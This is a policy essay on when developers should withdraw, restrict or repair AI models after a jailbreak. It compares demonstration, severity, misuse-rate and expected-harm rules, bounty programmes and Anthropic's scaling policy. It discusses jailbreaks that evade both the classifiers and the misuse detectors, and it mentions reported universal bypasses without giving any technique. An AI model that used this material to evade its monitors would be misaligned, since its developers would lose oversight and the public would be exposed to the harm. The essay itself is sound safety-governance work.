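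This approach works best for slow projects, such as an amateur's attempt to develop a pathogen. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. Many cyberattacks are fast, so a developer of a model like Fable 5 would need a much shorter deadline, and for the quickest attacks it might have to restrict access before it had a fix.

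The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions can partly make up for this uncertainty, but making every assumption cautious will produce too many false alarms. Even so, the method gives a developer a more specific reason to act than the existence of a jailbreak, and it can justify acting before anyone has been harmed.

### Choosing the limit

Neither the formula nor the safety case can determine how much expected harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries set that limit. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each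 plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Between those two nuclear limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A similar pair of limits would suit decisions about AI models. Above the upper limit, the developer would withdraw the model. Between the limits, it could keep the model online but would have to keep improving its safeguards. Below the lower limit, it could fix new bypasses as routine maintenance.

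Regulators have mostly copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Others have looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, and a few have systematically compared costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator could therefore find an existing limit to support almost any level of caution.

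Some regulators set stricter limits for larger accidents than expected harm alone would justify. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the probability of an accident that kills 10 people may be at most 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion. When the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold.

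A similar rule for financial losses would weight each loss by the square of its size. The universal bypass in the invented example would then be 4 million times worse than the narrow ones, instead of 40 times worse. That penalty is probably too extreme for losses that a society can insure or share, but some extra caution is reasonable for harms that nobody can reverse. Without that caution, keeping the model with the universal bypass online would be justified if withdrawing it cost each of 200 million users more than one cent a week.

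Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally choose the limits, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. They also recommend choosing a limit before anyone estimates a particular model's risk, because a company that already knows the estimate has a strong reason to call it acceptable. The benefits of AI models should influence where the limit lies, but for the same reason, a company shouldn't be able to raise it after a jailbreak by claiming that its model is unusually valuable. In June, Anthropic and the government were trying to settle the standard and apply it on the same day.

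Developers have published few usable limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies and scored all of them below 25% on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) found the same problem with "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in policies on biological weapons.

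Anterola and colleagues modelled how much a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to the global cost of cybercrime, estimated at about $500 billion a year. As one benchmark they used $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access would allow to stay below that benchmark. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

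These figures are too uncertain to use as a withdrawal limit. The paper describes its inputs as the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, and its estimate of global losses could plausibly range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The comparison is also inexact, because SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of attacks. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to propose a number.

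Even for cybersecurity, they base their proposed minimum standard on a model's capabilities rather than on the dollar estimate. It would require additional safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least some of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This approach follows the advice of Koessler and colleagues, who would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. They think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

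### Who has the data

A developer whose model might be withdrawn controls most of the evidence about the model's misuse. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to estimate risk as low, and that these estimates are easy to adjust because they are uncertain. A company could lower its estimate by choosing a slightly smaller probability at each of several steps, and no single choice would look dishonest.

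Governments, however, have some of the necessary data. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but intelligence agencies know more about attackers' numbers, skills and intentions, and about weaknesses in national infrastructure, so neither can make a good estimate alone. In June, Anthropic could not easily judge how many hostile groups were trying to get into Fable 5, nor could officials easily judge what the bypass added.

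An estimate based on red-teaming also depends less on private data than a misuse rate does. Outside testers can measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards without reading customers' conversations. They would need the developer's help with other inputs. Anterola and colleagues list several that an auditor should examine, including how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring, and how often they take over legitimate accounts. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall result.

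These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it. Until outsiders can check the inputs, a developer's claim that its model is below a limit deserves about as much confidence as the severity score that the developer assigns to a jailbreak.

### Delay and failing detectors

Waiting for misuse to reach a set level means waiting for people to be harmed. For catastrophic risks, this is a decisive objection to using a misuse rate alone, because the first recorded case could be the catastrophe.

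This objection is weaker against a limit on expected harm, because a developer can recalculate expected harm as soon as it learns of a jailbreak. In the safety-case example, a published universal jailbreak would require action even before anyone had used it. An expected-harm limit and a demonstrated-bypass trigger would therefore usually lead to the same decision about a severe, public jailbreak of a very capable model. They would differ over bypasses that are narrow, hard to use or no better than other tools.

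The developer still needs time to make the calculation. Properly estimating the capability gain from Amazon's bypass would have taken longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had. A developer could estimate in advance how much harm each broad type of jailbreak would cause, so that when one is reported it only has to identify the type.

A jailbreak that evades both the safeguards and the detector can also lower the measured misuse rate while true misuse rises. Suppose a developer would withdraw its model if it detected 1,000 successful misuses a week. If the true number rises from 1,100 to 1,800 while the share detected drops from 80% to 40%, the detected number falls from 880 to 720 and the model stays online.

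The developer could correct its count of misuse if it knew that the detector had got worse. To check, it could have red-teamers regularly send disguised attacks through the live system and record how many the detector catches. If the share caught falls below a set level, the threshold should require the developer to treat the misuse rate as unknown and not use a low count as evidence of safety.

The safety-case method handles this problem better. When detectors get worse, the developer bans fewer accounts and red-teamers get past the safeguards sooner. The estimate of expected harm goes up, as it should, while the count of observed misuse goes down. But this works only if the red team knows about the new jailbreak or finds it on its own.

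### Guessed probabilities

The estimate for the universal bypass depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 chance that a misuse leads to a $100 billion loss. At 1 in 40,000, the bypass would be as harmful as the narrow ones, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be less harmful. No one has enough data on such events to tell which of these probabilities is right.

Breaking an attack into steps makes each judgement easier, but errors can compound. If experts overestimate the probability of each of five steps by a factor of two, their overall estimate will be 32 times too high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models AI-assisted cyberattacks, accounts for this by treating its inputs as uncertain and sampling many combinations of them. The resulting range shows uncertainty that a single number would hide, but its accuracy still depends on the experts' judgements.

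Supporters of expected-harm thresholds reply that every withdrawal rule relies on a guess about the probability of serious harm, even if no one writes it down, and that writing it down at least lets others challenge it. Officials who withdraw a model after any jailbreak are acting as if serious harm is likely enough to justify withdrawal, while a company that keeps its model online is acting as if it isn't.

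An expected-harm estimate can also show which fact would settle a dispute. Anterola and colleagues' assumptions imply a figure of $67 billion a year, or about $1.3 billion a week, which can serve as a rough estimate of the harm if everyone could use Mythos-level hacking abilities. If there was a 5% chance that Amazon's bypass gave attackers those abilities, the expected harm would be about $64 million a week, compared with about $130,000 if the chance was 1 in 10,000. Both figures are probably far too high for June, because the bypass was not public and attackers would have needed time to exploit it. But they differ by a factor of 500, and the harder test that Mowshowitz proposed would have given strong evidence of which was closer.

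Where no test can narrow the range, a decision-maker can work out the probability at which withdrawal becomes worthwhile and ask whether the evidence clearly puts the true value above or below it. If it doesn't, the answer depends on how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that looks for options with acceptable results across many possible futures, but note that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. For a suspected universal bypass, the method would tend to favour temporary restrictions, which do relatively little harm if the fear turns out to be wrong.

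### A baseline that excuses everyone

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds compared with what would happen without it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for this comparison, one without modern AI and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use.

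As with severity scores, if the baseline includes other models, one badly protected model lowers the added harm attributed to all its rivals. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* suggests that companies do face this pressure. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

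A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk of disaster. The commenter's arithmetic is right. The total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. But the example strengthens the post's main complaint, because each developer can say that stopping alone would change very little even though disaster is almost certain.

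Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in total risk. European transport regulators use a similar baseline, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That works for railways, where the existing system has a long safety record. It offers much less protection if the existing system is a competitor's AI model released a few months ago with weak safeguards.

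The two baselines suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to withdraw one model while others stay online should include those others in the baseline, because it wants to know what the withdrawal would change. When it is deciding how much risk the whole industry may create, it should use a baseline without modern AI. Otherwise no developer would be responsible for harm that any of several models could have enabled.

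A regulator could therefore set two limits, one on the harm each model adds beyond what existing tools allow and one on the harm all models together add compared with a world without them. If the combined harm passed its limit, the regulator would start with the models that were easiest to misuse, and their developers could not defend themselves by pointing to one another's models. Based on FAR.AI's July tests, the regulator would have started with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5, which the government had taken offline a month earlier, would have been among the last.

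## Handling a bypass that is known but not fixed

Anthropic needed more than two weeks to repair Fable 5 to the government's satisfaction, and users had no access to the model during that time. Usually, though, a model is still online when its developer learns of a bypass. While working on a repair, the developer has several options besides leaving the model as it is or withdrawing it.

### How a developer repairs a model

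*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an incident-response plan for AI developers that separates containment from remediation. Containment limits the damage, for example by closing the account of a user who is designing a pathogen. It is quick but comes too late if the user has already circulated the design. Remediation fixes the underlying fault so that other users can't do the same.

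Fixing a jailbreak often means retraining a classifier, and a few examples can be enough to block a known technique. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several defences that learn from newly observed attacks. Two of them cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold after a single example of each attack strategy. One gave a classifier extra training on the examples, and the other blocked text that matched certain patterns. Every defence also helped against variants it had not seen, but pattern matching lost noticeably more of its effectiveness on them than the retrained classifier did.

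A 15-fold reduction in a jailbreak's success rate may not stop a patient attacker. Suppose the rate falls from 60% to 4%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. The repair still helps, partly because the developer is more likely to detect 25 suspicious requests than one or two.

The quickest repair is to widen the safety margin by lowering the classifier's cutoff, which a developer can do almost immediately. Training the classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work on one such update. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it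 still caught dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues say a developer should also test whether a repair has caused new faults, which takes more time.

Developers and researchers disagree about how long a fix should take. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to an AI Frontiers article by Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. They reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The *Rapid Response* results support them on techniques already reported. Google's description better fits the harder problem of making a model resist techniques that nobody has reported yet.

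Repairs also become less effective over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data, and its accuracy fell over the following nine months because attackers' methods changed. Retraining it every week on fresh human labels would be expensive. The paper found that the detector could instead learn from its own labels for new data, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to keep up. That probably wouldn't help with a sudden new technique, since a detector that missed the attack would label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

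### Measures short of withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues also listed the intermediate measures that later proposals build on. These "deployment corrections", which developers can combine, fall into five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its abilities or features, restrictions on its permitted uses, and shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) kept almost the same list and stressed that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for using each measure. In June 2026, CNAS proposed that the government also help protect the systems that attackers are most likely to target, a measure that does not restrict the model.

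| Measure | What it costs | How attackers can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Little for most users, though some bans are mistaken | Open new accounts or steal existing ones |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Legitimate experts lose the stronger model | Disguise the request so that the classifier doesn't recognise it |
| Allowing only verified users | Vetting takes time and excludes people who can't prove who they are | Take over a verified account, or pass the vetting dishonestly |
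| Capping the number of requests | Slows down heavy users | Get what they need in a few requests |
| Removing features, such as the use of other software | Breaks products that depend on the feature | Carry out the missing steps by hand |
| Blocking a region | Everyone there loses access | Disguise their location |

Fable 5 sends requests that a classifier flags as risky to a weaker model, but this doesn't stop a jailbreak that gets past the classifier. Until the jailbreak is fixed, the developer would have to send every request in the affected field to the weaker model. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give a weapons developer significant help. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

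People with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results got answers from a weaker model, though an update on 7 August made this about 85% less common. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Verified access can restore the model to some of those experts. Listed partners have access to Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers biology professionals several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a biology access programme for that model too. A developer that has such a programme before a jailbreak appears can block public use of the model in the affected field and keep serving the people who need it most. Setting one up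 during an incident would be much slower.

Verifying customers is less effective if attackers can get into approved accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, a company can't block a stream of jailbreaks fast enough. It considers keeping the model available only to approved customers, but decides that attackers could hack into their accounts and withdraws the model from everyone.

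Usage caps are useful against harms that grow with volume. In another scenario, a company raises its limit on hourly requests, and users build automated agents that somebody then uses in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the restriction several months later. A cap like this would do little against a jailbreak that reveals a critical software flaw in a single answer.

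Regional limits are rarely a good response to a jailbreak, because a technique that works in one country works in all of them. They make more sense when the threat or the legal problem comes from a particular place. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's blocking of users in Italy as evidence that developers can already restrict access by region. But Anthropic could not have used location to identify the foreign nationals inside the United States whom the June order covered.

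Shutting down a model is more disruptive the longer people have depended on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products relied on either by then. For models in wider use, they recommend agreeing in advance with safety-critical customers on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also want contracts to allow for these interruptions, so that a developer doesn't restore a dangerous model just to meet its promised uptime.

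### One bypass under four rules

An invented case shows how the choice of rule affects when a developer takes each measure. A researcher privately reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, and the developer reproduces it the same day. The jailbreak gets the model to find a type of flaw in widely used software that no other public model can find, but unblocks nothing else. Before the report, about 400 of the model's roughly 100 million weekly conversations were successful misuses, all minor and all possible with other tools.

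A strict demonstration rule requires withdrawal after any reproducible jailbreak. A severity rule requires it at CJS-4, the top level of Anthropic's scale, but this jailbreak scores CJS-3 while it is secret. A misuse-rate rule requires withdrawal when successful misuse exceeds one conversation in 100,000 or 1,000 conversations a week. Under an expected-harm rule, the developer chooses the option with the lowest combined harm from misuse and loss to users.

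For the expected-harm rule, assume each successful use of the jailbreak adds $20,000 of expected harm. Withdrawing the model costs users $5 million a week. Limiting security work to verified users costs $500,000 a week and prevents 90% of the misuse. The developer expects some misuse even while the technique is secret, because other people may find it too.

| | Day 0 | Day 14, no fix | First week after publication | Second week after publication |
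|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful uses of the jailbreak per week, without restrictions | 5 | 40 | 300 | 900 |
| Weekly total if the developer does nothing | $0.1 million | $0.8 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Weekly total if it limits security work to verified users | $0.51 million | $0.58 million | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |
| Weekly total if it withdraws the model | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

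Suppose a repair then blocks 98% of attempts, and successful misuse falls by the same proportion, from 900 a week to 18. If the developer does only what each rule requires, it acts as follows.

| Rule | Day 0 | Day 14, no fix | After publication | After the 98% repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict demonstration | Withdraw | Keep offline | Keep offline | Keep offline while anyone can still reproduce the jailbreak |
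| Severity of CJS-4 | Keep online | Withdraw only if the scorer raises the level | Withdraw | Restore if the new score is lower |
| Misuse rate | Keep online | Keep online | Withdraw in the second week | Restore |
| Expected harm | Keep online | Limit security work to verified users | Keep the limit | Lift the limit |

The strict demonstration rule costs users $10 million in the first two weeks and prevents at most about $1.6 million of expected harm. Its supporters would object that the $20,000 figure is a guess and that a hostile intelligence service might already have the technique. But even if each misuse did 50 times as much harm, verified access, which the rule does not include as an option, would still have the lowest total on day 0, at $1 million a week against $5 million for withdrawal.

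Under the severity rule, a jailbreak's discoverability score rises as soon as the technique is public. On day 14 the outcome depends on the scorer's judgement, because Anthropic's draft allows but doesn't require the scorer to raise a level when no repair is near. The jailbreak may also have changed by then. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute took only days to extend its single-question jailbreak of Fable 5 to long, multi-step tasks. A developer using this rule should therefore rescore a jailbreak every few days until a repair is ready.

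Under the misuse-rate rule, the misuse count reaches 700 in the first week after publication and 1,300 in the second. By the time the developer acts, attackers have used the jailbreak about 1,200 times since publication, adding $24 million of expected harm. If the developer's detector catches only half of misuse, the measured counts are 350 and 650, so the model stays online.

The expected-harm rule never requires withdrawal here, but only because verification works well. If verification prevented less than 75% of the misuse, withdrawal would be the option with the lowest expected harm in the second week after publication. A developer that relies on this rule needs to test its verification system before depending on it.

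### Several open bypasses at once

Models often have more than one unfixed bypass. For example, 0DIN found that 11 old jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5 at launch.

Under strict demonstration, one bypass is enough for withdrawal, so a second only adds to what the developer must fix before the model returns. A developer that has fixed four of five bypasses must still keep the model withdrawn, just as if it had fixed none, so it has little reason to fix the easy ones first.

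A severity rule usually scores each bypass separately. Suppose one bypass gets a model to find flaws in software and another gets it to write code that exploits a known flaw. Each might be medium severity, but an attacker with both can do far more. Anthropic's draft lets the scorer raise the level in such cases, but someone has to notice first that the two bypasses can be combined.

The misuse rate counts harm from every bypass, including those nobody has reported. But it doesn't show which bypass to fix first unless reviewers record the technique used in each case.

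Expected harm is hardest to calculate when several bypasses are open at once, because the developer can't simply add the separate estimates. If two jailbreaks unlock the same ability, attackers who would use it 40 times a week need only one of them. Adding the two estimates would give 80 uses, and repairing one jailbreak would leave nearly all the harm in place. If two jailbreaks are dangerous only in combination, adding the estimates gives too low a total, and repairing either one removes most of the harm. The developer should therefore estimate the harm from all open bypasses together, then estimate how much would remain after each set of repairs it could finish soon.

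### What software security does with unrepaired flaws

Software companies have dealt with known but unrepaired flaws for decades. By convention, a researcher who finds one tells the company privately and agrees to an embargo, typically of a few months, before publishing. AI Frontiers describes how the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has arranged such embargoes since 1988 and helped the affected companies coordinate repairs. The company gets time to repair the flaw but can't keep it secret indefinitely, because the researcher will eventually publish.

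The developer of a hosted model could accept a shorter embargo, because it can repair the model for everyone at once without waiting for customers to install anything. But publication carries an added risk, because other developers' models may have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish a general description after the repair or the end of the embargo, but keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. With an agreed date, the developer in the invented case would also know when to expect the jump in misuse and could limit access the day before.

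The US government keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A government alert that Cal Poly republished calls it a "living list", and federal agencies had to repair each listed flaw by a due date. The catalogue works like a misuse threshold set at one confirmed case. A flaw can't be listed before the first attack, and Resilient Cyber notes that the catalogue's record of confirmed attacks is less complete than a commercial alternative's.

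Another tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 pieces of information about each flaw and attackers' activity. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author has long criticised relying on severity scores alone, an organisation that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do to a particular organisation, so it supplies the probability in an expected-harm estimate but not the size of the loss.

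The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued directive BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Fable 5. The directive tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that the deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, depending on several signs of risk, and that the lowest-risk flaws can wait until the next scheduled upgrade. Inside Privacy adds that AI was one reason for the change, because it has increased the number of flaws people find and shortened the time before attackers use them.

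One part of the government was accepting known, unrepaired flaws in its own systems in the same week that another part ordered a model offline over one such flaw. The comparison is loose, because an agency that defers a repair mostly puts itself at risk, while a jailbroken model can be used against anyone. Even so, a schedule of risk-based deadlines would have been more useful to officials and Anthropic than a 90-minute demand.

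Copying the other tools would require data that only developers have. Attacks on ordinary software leave traces on victims' networks, where security companies can record them, but evidence that someone used a jailbreak is mostly in the developer's private logs. Developers could start with a shared catalogue of jailbreaks that attackers have used, listing the affected models, the date of the first known misuse and the date of the repair, without describing the technique. After a few years, the catalogue might contain enough cases to support a prediction score.

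### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A developer can't fix a bypass it doesn't know about. In August 2026, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic sets its payments at its own discretion, using an internal rubric. According to AI Frontiers, participants may not disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, and it is unclear whether they may warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

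Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers, though the programme doesn't pay. Anthropic said in June that it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to the pressure on Anthropic after the withdrawal. This is plausible, because a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon would be at least as serious as a cybersecurity one.

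Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a technique. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper says he used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but SpaceXAI would presumably have answered him if it wanted such reports.

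Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars quoted in the article warn that a record of known risks could later help prove the developer negligent. A strict withdrawal rule would add to that fear.

Researchers who can't find a suitable channel for reporting a jailbreak may publish it or sell it. A smaller company or an independent researcher could try a general contact address. Anthropic invited reports this way in 2024 from people outside its bounty programme. But AI Frontiers reports that even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, has had to rely on personal contacts to get attention. It also reports that the companies dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

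Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert and share what they learn with one another. Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time under an embargo, and publish how long each developer took to repair its models. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released an early version of part of this, an open-source tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, though developers don't have to respond to it.

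CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and decide when it is safe to tell the public. The agencies could do this faster than a new organisation, and CAISI has already tested Fable 5. But researchers may hesitate to report a jailbreak to a government that could withdraw the model because of it. An independent clearinghouse would have the same problem to some extent, because it would also notify governments. Either system would work better if everyone knew beforehand which findings could lead to withdrawal.

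### Repairs without withdrawal since July 2026

Few public accounts describe jailbreaks that a developer has fixed since July while keeping its model online, and nobody publishes repair times in a comparable form. The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol is at least evidence that withdrawal is not the usual response. When AI Frontiers reported the jailbreak, it still described the model as OpenAI's flagship, but it didn't say whether or when OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak.

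Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, about two months after launch, is the best-documented change, but it fixed overblocking, not a bypass. A developer could handle a serious jailbreak in the same order, first blocking the whole affected field and then reopening the harmless parts as the repair improves.

With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic began letting users search for software vulnerabilities, though they still can't use the model to develop exploits. Partly because of this change, the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Most of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 in June would probably need no jailbreak in Fable 5.1, and only the exploit code would clearly still be blocked.

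A developer can remove a bypass by permitting the behaviour. This is reasonable when other public models can do the same thing, and it gives defenders a better tool. But it would be a serious loophole in any rule based on demonstrated bypasses, because a company could avoid withdrawing its model by redefining the behaviour as allowed. Such a rule would need a list of prohibited behaviours that the developer can't change by itself while a report is open.

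### What to show before restoring access

O'Brien and colleagues want "an extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that can demonstrably cause a catastrophe, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. One form of shutdown they list bans redeployment until an independent review approves it. If no fix is good enough, they think the developer should retire the model.

The standard for restoring a model has to match the reason for withdrawing it. If officials withdraw a model because somebody bypassed its safeguards and then demand safeguards that nobody can bypass, the model can never return. Under a severity rule, the developer should show that the remaining bypasses fall below the severity limit. Under an expected-harm rule, the developer should show that the model now adds less harm than keeping it offline would cause.

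Testers first need to show that the reported technique has stopped working, which takes many attempts. If 300 attempts in a row fail, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the technique works less than 1% of the time. If a few attempts still succeed, as with Fable 5's new classifier, an independent reviewer should judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker.

Testing variants of the bypass matters more than retesting the original, because a repair may block only the original wording. People who know how the technique and the repair work should spend a set amount of time trying to make the technique work again. They should also test whether it now produces other kinds of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's announcement of its June repair included no results for variants.

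The developer should also report how many more harmless requests the repaired model refuses. Otherwise the model could pass every test by refusing every request in an entire field. That may be acceptable for a few weeks, as it was in biology, but users and officials should know that the restriction is temporary and the repair is unfinished. The developer must also give outside testers the same version it releases, which OpenAI failed to do when it gave the UK's AI Security Institute a misconfigured copy of GPT-5.5.

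The developer has to search its stored conversations to find out whether anyone used the jailbreak before the withdrawal, because tests of the repaired model can't show this. It also has to warn anyone whose systems attackers may have targeted and tell other developers whose models may have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend reviewing the root cause, including why testing before launch missed the fault.

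The developer can then restore access in stages, starting with verified users. Mythos 5, for example, came back to its approved partners five days before Fable 5 came back to the public. At each stage, the developer can watch for attempts to revive the technique and return to the previous stage if one succeeds.

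## Who can order a withdrawal, and under which rules

The developer of a hosted model usually decides alone whether to restrict it, withdraw it or leave it online while a bypass remains unfixed. Governments can sometimes overrule that decision. Hardly any of the relevant company or government rules specify how serious a bypass has to be to warrant withdrawal.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised not to deploy a model at the policy's third safety level, ASL-3, if testing by world-class red-teamers showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This was close to a demonstrated-bypass trigger, because a test result would decide whether the model could be deployed, but it applied before release and only to catastrophic misuse. The company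 also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) replaced lists of specific safeguards with standards for what the safeguards had to achieve. According to the changelog in the policy's current version (2026), models for general access still had to pass intensive red-teaming, while models for trusted users could rely on access controls and monitoring. Anthropic later made much the same distinction between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

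The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also had a rule for models already in use, which the May 2025 edition lists under restricting deployment. If a model needed stronger safeguards and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would take the model down and replace it with a less capable one until it could meet the standard.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. The company now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

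The current edition, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need to show that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could help with more advanced weapons work, the standard also covers well-funded groups.

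A single jailbreak doesn't necessarily fail this test. If it works only now and then, or if the developer blocks it within a day, attackers can't use it reliably or for long. The test is about the level of risk but sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the policy; for instance, it would consider its AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

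The policy also has no threshold for cyber misuse. The changelog for version 3.4 lists no change on this point, so the edition in force in June had the same gap. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 concerned cybersecurity, so the best-known dispute over withdrawing a model fell outside Anthropic's main safety thresholds. Anthropic's usage policy covers other kinds of misuse, but it governs what users may do and doesn't specify when the company has to take a model offline.

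The rule about replacing a deployed model is also gone. Version 3.4 instead lists situations, which depend on Anthropic's competitors, in which the company would delay development or deployment. If it had a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models could make that argument, it would delay until it could too. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it isn't bound to. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

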